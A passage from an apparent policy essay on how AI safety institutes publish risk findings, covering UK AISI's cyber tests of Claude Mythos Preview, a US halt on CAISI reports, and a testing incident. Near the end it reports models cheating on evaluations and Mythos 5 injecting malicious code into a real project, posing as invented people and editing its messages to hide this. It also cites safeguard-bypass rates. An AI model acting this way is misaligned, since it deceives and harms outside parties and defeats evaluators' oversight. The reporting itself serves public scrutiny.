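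American tornado warnings provide more systematic evidence. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. People do seem to stop listening after repeated false alarms, which is a good reason to make warnings accurate. It isn't a good reason to systematically understate danger, because that reduces false alarms only by leaving more people unwarned when the danger is real.

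Even an honest institute will often look alarmist. Of the events it gives a 60% chance, about four in ten should not happen. Journalists may call each of these a false alarm, particularly if they reported the forecast as a prediction that the event would happen. The institute needs to state the probability prominently and keep a public record of its forecasts so that people can judge them as a whole.

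Wording can also make people overestimate a risk. In October 1995, five months before the BSE announcement, a British drug safety committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The pills raised the risk from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women heard only that the risk had doubled, and stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

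The committee's warning was true and prompt, but it still did serious harm. Giving the two absolute figures probably would have helped, though publishing the increase in steps wouldn't have. An AI institute could make the same mistake by announcing that a model had doubled a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous substance without saying that the chance had risen from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

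### How often people panic

Much of the case for a mild first statement depends on the belief that people will panic. Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that they don't, at least if panic means fleeing or grabbing things without regard for others. Enrico Quarantelli argued in the 1950s that such behaviour was uncommon and arose only under particular conditions. Lee Clarke's 2002 review of the evidence, *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, reached a similar conclusion. John Drury and colleagues interviewed survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found far more accounts of people helping strangers than pushing past them.

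These studies mostly concern fires, bombings and other immediate physical dangers. Officials who withhold a risk assessment usually fear slower harms, such as months of anxiety or empty shops. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* covers a case closer to what they fear. In 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a military nerve agent. A month later, 40.6% of local people surveyed reported at least some anxiety, but only 7.0% reported high anxiety and 5.2% thought the risk to themselves was high.

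Anxiety varied a good deal between events. In an earlier survey, 2.1% of people in Britain reported high anxiety in the early stages of the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The figure was 29.7% among British nationals in Japan during the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In Salisbury, people who thought that they or someone close to them might have been exposed, or that the attack had been aimed at the wider public, tended to respond differently from others. So an institute may be able to limit anxiety by saying clearly who is at risk.

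People also changed their behavior. In the Salisbury survey, 18.6% said they had deliberately gone into the city less, so alarm would have lost shopkeepers some business even though hardly anyone panicked. Officials tend to call this sort of reaction panic when it may just be caution. A family that eats chicken for a few months while scientists investigate beef loses very little, although a beef farmer may lose a great deal. The British government was trying to protect farmers' incomes partly by influencing what families believed about beef.

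Bank runs remain an exception. A few AI findings might set off a similar rush, such as a report that criminals can now empty accounts at a particular bank. An institute with such a finding would have a strong case for warning the bank first.

### Scientists who err on the mild side

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists have tended to understate dangers. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, they compared earlier projections, mainly those in the UN climate panel's reports, with what had happened since. They found some predictions that were too high, but more that were too low. If scientists tended to exaggerate dangers instead, officials would have some reason to tone their findings down.

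The panel's 2007 projection of sea-level rise shows how this can happen. Scientists knew that ice sheets might slide into the sea faster as the world warmed, but they couldn't agree on how to model it. The panel therefore projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, excluding any future acceleration in ice flow. It said so in the report, but many readers would have remembered only the range and mistaken it for a complete estimate, even though it left out one of the largest risks.

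Brysse and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to the habits of the profession. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and expect colleagues to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. A scientist who raises a false alarm may lose her reputation, while one who understates a danger can say that the evidence was incomplete. Those publicly accused of alarmism may become even more cautious. The paper covers one field and compares only predictions that could already be checked, so it can't show that scientists always err this way.

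It is compatible with Ioannidis's finding that striking results tend to shrink, because the two concern different kinds of publication. Journals and readers pick out individual studies partly because their results are dramatic. An assessment report passes through many authors and reviewers, each of whom can ask to soften a phrase or remove something that nobody can measure well. A single frightening test score is more like the medical studies, while an institute's final report is more like the climate panel's reports, because the developer and several government departments have commented on it.

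Because AI tests can also miss some of what a model can do, officials who soften the wording to avoid alarm are probably correcting in the wrong direction. They may not know how cautious the testers have already been. As a precaution, the testers could write down their own probability, with their reasons, before anyone responsible for public relations sees the draft. The institute could then compare that figure with the published one, and anyone who wanted a lower number would have to cite evidence for it.

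## The UK institute's published results on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network without human help. The institute named the model and published its scores about a week after Anthropic announced it. Two years earlier, it had published results without naming the models.

### From colour names to a named model

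The institute published its first results in May 2024, on five models that the public could already use. UK AISI (2024) called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The best ones solved more than half of the hacking puzzles written for high-school students but made almost no progress on those for university students. Simple tricks got past the safeguards, and the Green model answered up to 28% of the institute's own harmful questions without any tricks. Each developer received detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions. By then the institute had also tested a model before its release, according to AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, but gave no results from that test.

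Late in 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published two joint reports on named models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks after the model's release, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1's. Both companies saw the findings before releasing the models. The American institute published its biology results both times, while the British one withheld its own.

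Because both reports named the models, readers could see that the best score had risen between them. In November, the upgraded Claude scored 36% on the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the highest of four models. In December, the institute compared o1 with the same four models, and the best of those four scored 46%. The models had not changed, so the rise probably came from the testing set-up or from chance. The testers had adjusted their software that month because o1 had trouble using tools.

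A year later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined the institute's results from research on more than 30 systems and showed how the best scores had risen. The best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The institute deliberately did not compare models or developers, and it withheld the details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse.

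In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government said it wanted to "cut through hype and misinformation". Its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more positive than the findings. It reported "huge strides" in safeguards and a roughly 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to get round them. That figure came from two models' handling of requests for help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The institute had found much less progress in other areas. The press release did mention that every system remained vulnerable, but a reader who remembered only the 40-fold figure would have thought safeguards in general had improved that much.

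### What Mythos Preview did in the tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results from two types of test. In the first, the model had to find hidden flags at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

Each of those challenges tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

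Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement, since a model with a true success rate between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce it. But even a modest rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. At 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The test had no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a well-run company the failed attempts might alert someone before one succeeded.

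The institute mentioned this weakness and several others. The simulated network lacked human defenders and common security tools, and the model started with access to it. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

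Another limitation made the model look weaker than it was. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still getting further as it approached the cap. The institute published a chart of progress against tokens used, so readers could judge what a more patient or better-funded attacker might achieve.

The AI Security Institute's preparation probably helped it publish so quickly. In its account of early lessons, the institute said that it designs its tests, drafts its report and approves both before it starts work on a new model. Staff then mostly have to run the tests, check the results and fill in the numbers.

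In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That rise could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before, which makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with a model that could do this.

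According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had given the newer version to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. The institute received it only after publishing its first results. For about a month, the public had scores for a weaker model than the one companies were already using. The institute could report only on the version it had, and it did not soften the result.

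High scores can also be wrong if a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July that every model checked had sometimes tried to cheat, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking the testing software. The institute's staff read the records of its published tests by hand and, as far as they know, no model cheated successfully. They warned that cheating may become harder to spot as models improve. Models under test could also do harm outside the test. In July, the institute discovered that Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project (AISI, 2026).

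### The shrinking doubling time

The institute also estimates how fast AI models' hacking ability is growing. It works out how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, partly by timing experts, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' task length to double.

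| Source of the figure | Doubling time | When it became public | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's estimate, November 2025 | 8 months | December 2025 | 2.8 times |
| Institute's estimate, February 2026 | 4.7 months | May 2026 | 5.9 times |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 4 months | April 2026 | 8 times |

Businesses first heard of the faster rate on 15 April, when the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that the abilities of leading models were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". The institute had estimated 4.7 months in February, before it reported on Mythos Preview, and the ministers may have rounded this down or seen a newer calculation. The institute's estimate covered only the length of certain hacking tasks. Because the ministers gave their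 figure just after the Mythos result, a reader would naturally have thought that Mythos Preview had caused the change.

New models can explain only part of the fall in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. When the institute left out any one model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release caused the fall. Several releases together may have caused it, but the method also seems to have changed. The chart behind the eight-month figure went back to 2022, while the February estimate began in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step. If progress sped up then, leaving out the slower years would shorten the doubling time without any new model. The institute had also called eight months an upper bound in the body of its December report, though the summary said "roughly every eight months". The institute did not say how much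 each factor contributed.

The next change came almost entirely from new models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than a 4.7-month doubling time would predict, and the institute published results on both in April. It could not calculate a reliable new rate because the models had nearly reached the limit of its tests. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. The institute said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

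The delay left people with an outdated figure, although it did not cause the first revision. A company making plans in February would have found the eight-month estimate and expected models to handle tasks 2.8 times as long within a year, while the institute's newer figure implied 5.9 times. The company would have waited two months for ministers to give a rough version of the newer figure and about three for an explanation. There is no evidence that anyone held the estimate back to keep people calm, and checking it must have taken some time. Still, the institute could have published a short provisional notice in February without helping an attacker.

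### What readers could do with each kind of result

In 2024 a company using the Green model could not find out that this model was the most willing to answer harmful questions. The supplier knew, but its customers could not press it to improve. Everyone could still learn from the unnamed results not to rely on safeguards, because all the models had the same weakness. On 17 May that year, shortly before the results came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned UK AISI's reliance on voluntary access, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

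The combined 2025 report was more useful to lawmakers and anyone planning a security budget, because it showed how fast abilities were growing. But it did not help buyers choose between products, and outside researchers could not match the scores to models to check them against other tests.

Because the April result named the model, Epoch AI could include the institute's scores in its own index, and banks knew which company to ask for access. Criminals can learn from a named result which model to look for, though in this case Anthropic had already announced the model and limited who could use it. The developer can also get good publicity, since a government body has confirmed that its product is unusually powerful.

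Anthropic had already made alarming claims about Mythos Preview, so AISI did not contradict anyone by publishing its results. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. That report is better evidence than the Mythos Preview results that AISI will publish unwelcome news.

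Access remained voluntary, though. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute still has some pre-release access. It drew on its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published on 2 December, to warn that AI systems are becoming harder to supervise.

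### How officials and banks responded

The first reactions were to Anthropic's announcement. By 13 April the Bank of England planned to discuss the model with banks, the Treasury and other authorities, and Wall Street banks had started testing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The next day the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said regulators must quickly understand what the model meant for them, Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reported. The banks and regulators would probably have done much of this without the institute.

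Ministers relied on the institute's findings in their letter of 15 April. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, also had a letter in the Financial Times. The institute had given similar advice, such as installing updates and controlling who can access a network, and businesses could follow all of this advice without knowing how the model had broken in.

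Officials changed the description of the result slightly as they passed it on. The institute had called Mythos Preview "a step up" from earlier models. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that it was "substantially more capable" at attacks than anything the institute had tested before. The communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services that it was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ofcom still expressed concern, calling it a "clear escalation", but an operator who received both letters might have wondered how large the improvement was, which the scores would have shown more clearly.

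On 22 April a financial industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The sector had barely been able to use the model by then. More than five weeks later, Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reported that British banks still could not check their own systems with it. Bailey (2026) wrote in a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was considering whether firms' ability to recover from an attack was still adequate.

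By then the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had told firms how to prepare, in May, and the industry group had issued guidance in June. Bailey's letter also repeated the institute's main caveat, that success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target. British officials had handled the caveat about beef much less carefully. Bailey added that the limits on today's models might not last, and that rushing to install more patches could cause outages.

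### The dispute over hype

Some critics dismissed the restricted release as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that its release had not led to a disaster. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 sets of cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead of the trend.

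Epoch AI thought the two sides had partly been talking about different things. Some of the published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests that both models had almost completed, so those tests could not show a difference between them. The institute's network simulations were among the tests that raised Mythos Preview's score the most, so the index is only partly an independent check on the institute's result. But the model also did much better than its rivals on newer tests built by other researchers.

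Most tests in the index measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence is less clear on whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large software organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and more searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

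Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers already had. The security company XBOW was more impressed, calling Mythos Preview "a major advance". In XBOW's tests, it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, if given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

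The institute's claims mostly concerned breaking into systems, where the evidence for a large improvement is strongest. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about how dangerous Mythos Preview is, because Anthropic gave only about 50 companies access to it. That protection was likely to be temporary. The institute found that two leading models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, criminals could have expected a downloadable equivalent between August and November 2026.

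## The US order to stop publishing model evaluations

In June 2026, two months after UK AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview, American officials reportedly told CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. CAISI kept publishing reports about Chinese models. It had apparently published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024, so the order changed less than the press coverage suggested.

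### What CAISI published before June 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

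The announcement did not say that CAISI had published these evaluations, and CAISI had published very few. In late 2024, under its old name, it released the two joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It later reported on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which it evaluated in November 2025.

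That makes five public reports, or about one for every eight evaluations. NIST's online list of the centre's work is incomplete, so there may be a few more. But the share could be lower, because the announced total seems to include only evaluations done under agreements with developers. CAISI tests Chinese models by downloading them, and if the total excludes those tests, the public had seen two of the 40.

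The first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the centre as testing unreleased models and sharing information about them with the public, which makes publication sound more routine than it was.

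Some findings about American models reached the public through the developers. CyberScoop reported on a blog post in which OpenAI described its work with the American and British institutes and two new vulnerabilities found through the American tests. Such posts contain only the findings the company chooses to include.

### What the executive order says

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which later announced the cryptography findings, makes the final decision on whether a model qualifies after consulting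 the national cyber director and other officials.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only an advisory role in this. A May draft gave the department no role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order requires the departments to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. One senator read it as leaving this to the NSA director, but the sentence about the director more naturally refers to the threshold. Either way, the order gives a developer no right to see the results for its own model, and it doesn't mention informing the public.

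Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. BGR says the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

The order does not name CAISI or direct it to stop publishing. The order's testing process covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks.

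### The instruction and the unnamed sources

The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes an argument in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

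A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The sources linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But some officials complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group, so rivalry between departments may also have contributed.

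### The case for keeping results secret

A foreign intelligence service could learn things from CAISI's results that it can't easily find out otherwise. The centre tests some models before release and without their usual safeguards, so its scores show roughly what a thief would get by stealing the model. The service could use them to decide which company to break into first. Results published over several months would also show how fast American companies are improving and which skills their models still lack.

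Secrecy may also allow better tests. UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The NSA knows a great deal about how attackers get into such networks and could use that knowledge to design a test, but would be reluctant to if it had to explain the results publicly. Developers may also hand over more when the government promises confidentiality, as the order does, since a company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to take part.

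Defenders could still get help without a public report. The order creates a clearinghouse through which government agencies, AI companies and operators of essential services are supposed to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A hospital can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw. Officials can lift a pause in publishing later but can't take back a score that a rival has read, so a pause of a month or two was easy to defend while they were still working out what to classify.

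These arguments are strongest for unreleased models and for the details of the tests, and much weaker for the scores of a model whose abilities are already public. By June, UK AISI had publicly reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, so a similar American report would have given a foreign government little help.

The clearinghouse also can't tell lawmakers how fast AI models are getting better at attacks or whether voluntary testing is working, though it may tell a bank which update to install. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if large developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to identify the risks. Without published results, most lawmakers would struggle to tell whether any of this had happened.

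Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the department apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions. The government gave only vague security reasons. The danger may have been real, but customers who lost access could not judge whether it justified the ban.

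Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted much of the security case, praising the NSA's expertise and saying that the country couldn't ignore the risk of adversaries stealing its technology. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers and the companies that build models and tests, and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

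Budd's argument was about American competitiveness, and his main examples were the reports on DeepSeek. He did not specifically ask for reports on the dangers of American models, so an administration could satisfy much of his request by publishing only reports on Chinese models.

### What stopped and what continued

On 17 July, just over five weeks after the Journal's article, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also published results on Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. NIST's list then includes a joint exercise with UK AISI and an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 assessment came out on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

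| Period | Known reports on American models | Known reports on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 | None |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | None | DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| After the reported halt | None | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

Yet on 8 November *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because the GLM-5.3 assessment had come out seven weeks earlier. It is accurate if it refers to reports devoted to American models, but those did not stop suddenly, since none seems to have appeared for a year and a half before the instruction.

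The instruction may still have mattered a great deal. CAISI had just signed agreements with three more American developers, and several very capable models were about to come out. Officials may have stopped reports that CAISI was planning or had already written, and outsiders cannot count them.

The July report could be consistent with a halt in June if officials lifted the pause after a few weeks or never meant it to cover Chinese models. If they had lifted it completely, a report on at least one leading American model would probably have followed by the autumn. None is known, so an exception for Chinese models looks more likely. The centre may also have had too few people to write many public reports, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

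Officials may have chosen partly by whether a model was open-weight. The Chinese models in these reports all are, so anyone can download and run them. Withholding results on such a model protects very little, because a foreign government can test it too. The leading American models are mostly closed, so a rule that allowed reports only on open-weight models would have produced much the same list. A CAISI report on a strong American open-weight model would help show which rule officials were following. Country probably mattered as well, since assessing foreign models is one of the centre's official tasks.

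### What the public learns from reports on Chinese models

Criminals can download these models and remove their safeguards, so reports on them are useful to defenders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI judged the model's cyber skills to be about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

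AISI also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but level with an older Claude model on long ones. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A company that reads these reports can therefore get a fairly good idea of what attackers can now do with models that are free to download. It can also learn that it has less time than before to prepare for attackers to have the capabilities of today's closed models.

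CAISI also seems to have treated GLM-5.2 fairly. It reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack the model, and that the model resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did. An evaluator that only wanted to make Chinese products look bad would have had little reason to include these results.

The report also contains results for American models, because CAISI needed something to compare GLM-5.2 with. In ExploitBench, one of the two cyber tests, a model gets a version of the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. This version has a known flaw, and the model has to use it to build the most powerful attack it can. The model's score is the share of possible steps towards full control that it achieves across 41 flaws. The other cyber test consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

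| Model | ExploitBench score | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran these tests with some of the American models' safeguards switched off. The figures are therefore close to the kind covered by the security argument for keeping results secret, yet CAISI published them a few weeks after the reported halt. Either officials did not think publishing such scores was dangerous for models that people already knew about, or they did not notice the scores in an appendix.

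CAISI used the figures to show that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", which would reassure a reader worried about competition with China. But the same figures show that an American model scored more than two and a half times as high as the best Chinese open-weight model on a test of how well models build attacks, and a network manager would have good reason to find that alarming.

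The comparison also came late. CAISI published its scores for Mythos Preview more than three months after Anthropic announced the model, whereas UK AISI published its results in about a week. If CAISI reports on American models only to compare them with Chinese ones, when Americans see the results will depend partly on when Chinese companies release their models.

Comparisons can mislead people about safeguards too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested. This is a good reason to prefer the American models, but it doesn't show that their safeguards are adequate. UK AISI had reported in 2025 that every system it tested was vulnerable. A reader who saw only CAISI's reports could easily take "safer than the Chinese model" to mean "safe", although every sentence in them was true.

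Companies can partly make up for the missing government evaluations, but they have products to sell. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The finding is plausible and useful, but a customer choosing between GLM and Claude would have more reason to trust a government test. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report included a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though it did not test Mythos Preview's safeguards.

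### The secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that Kratsios and another technology official had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

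Later in September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy. But Cairncross's office then refused to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Hiding the rules is much harder to justify than hiding the results. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or how a developer can challenge a finding. The exact threshold is a more difficult case, because a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it during the test, much as a bank can arrange its loans to suit a stress test. But the developers in the scheme presumably have to know most of the rules to follow them, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors, researchers and the public.

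The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the tests are any good. The Brennan Center noted that CISA, the cyber-defence agency that shares responsibility for them, had lost a third of its staff. It also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the agencies had finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about a danger. The order doesn't answer either question, though the unpublished framework might.

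Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The documents seen so far contain no evidence of corruption, but nearly every page is redacted, so they would be unlikely to show any.

### White House oversight and first access

CAISI has also become less independent. ABC News reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's leaders had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

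The centre was poorly placed to resist pressure. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost his job as its director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But if someone softened a report that only a few officials would read, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with.

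American officials have also reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. A government naturally wants the first look at powerful technology built in its own country, and under the order the US already seeks access before a model goes to other trusted partners. But the request could reduce what the public learns, because UK AISI has become the main government source of test results that name American models.

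Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its launch. If UK AISI has to wait while American agencies take the full 30 days, it will have 12 days left. That is probably long enough for its automated tests but not for the expert work that follows a worrying score. Testing in both countries at once would avoid the delay, and the two institutes have worked together before. Otherwise, UK AISI would have to publish either a less certain result before the launch or a fuller one after people had started using the model.

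## The UK institute's report on its own testing incident

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests contacted real people over the internet and tried to deceive them. AISI told the public a week after finding out, then published its security changes and an analysis of the behaviour in October. In its first report, AISI stated the alarming conclusion immediately and acknowledged the biggest thing it didn't know. But AISI was reporting on its own failure, and the outside review it promised has not yet appeared.

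### From the alert to the October analyses

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. AISI had instructed agents based on seven models to break into two simulated networks and retrieve a piece of protected data. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download what they needed, as a human attacker could.

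According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to press for the code to be accepted, but a maintainer refused. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

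AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour.

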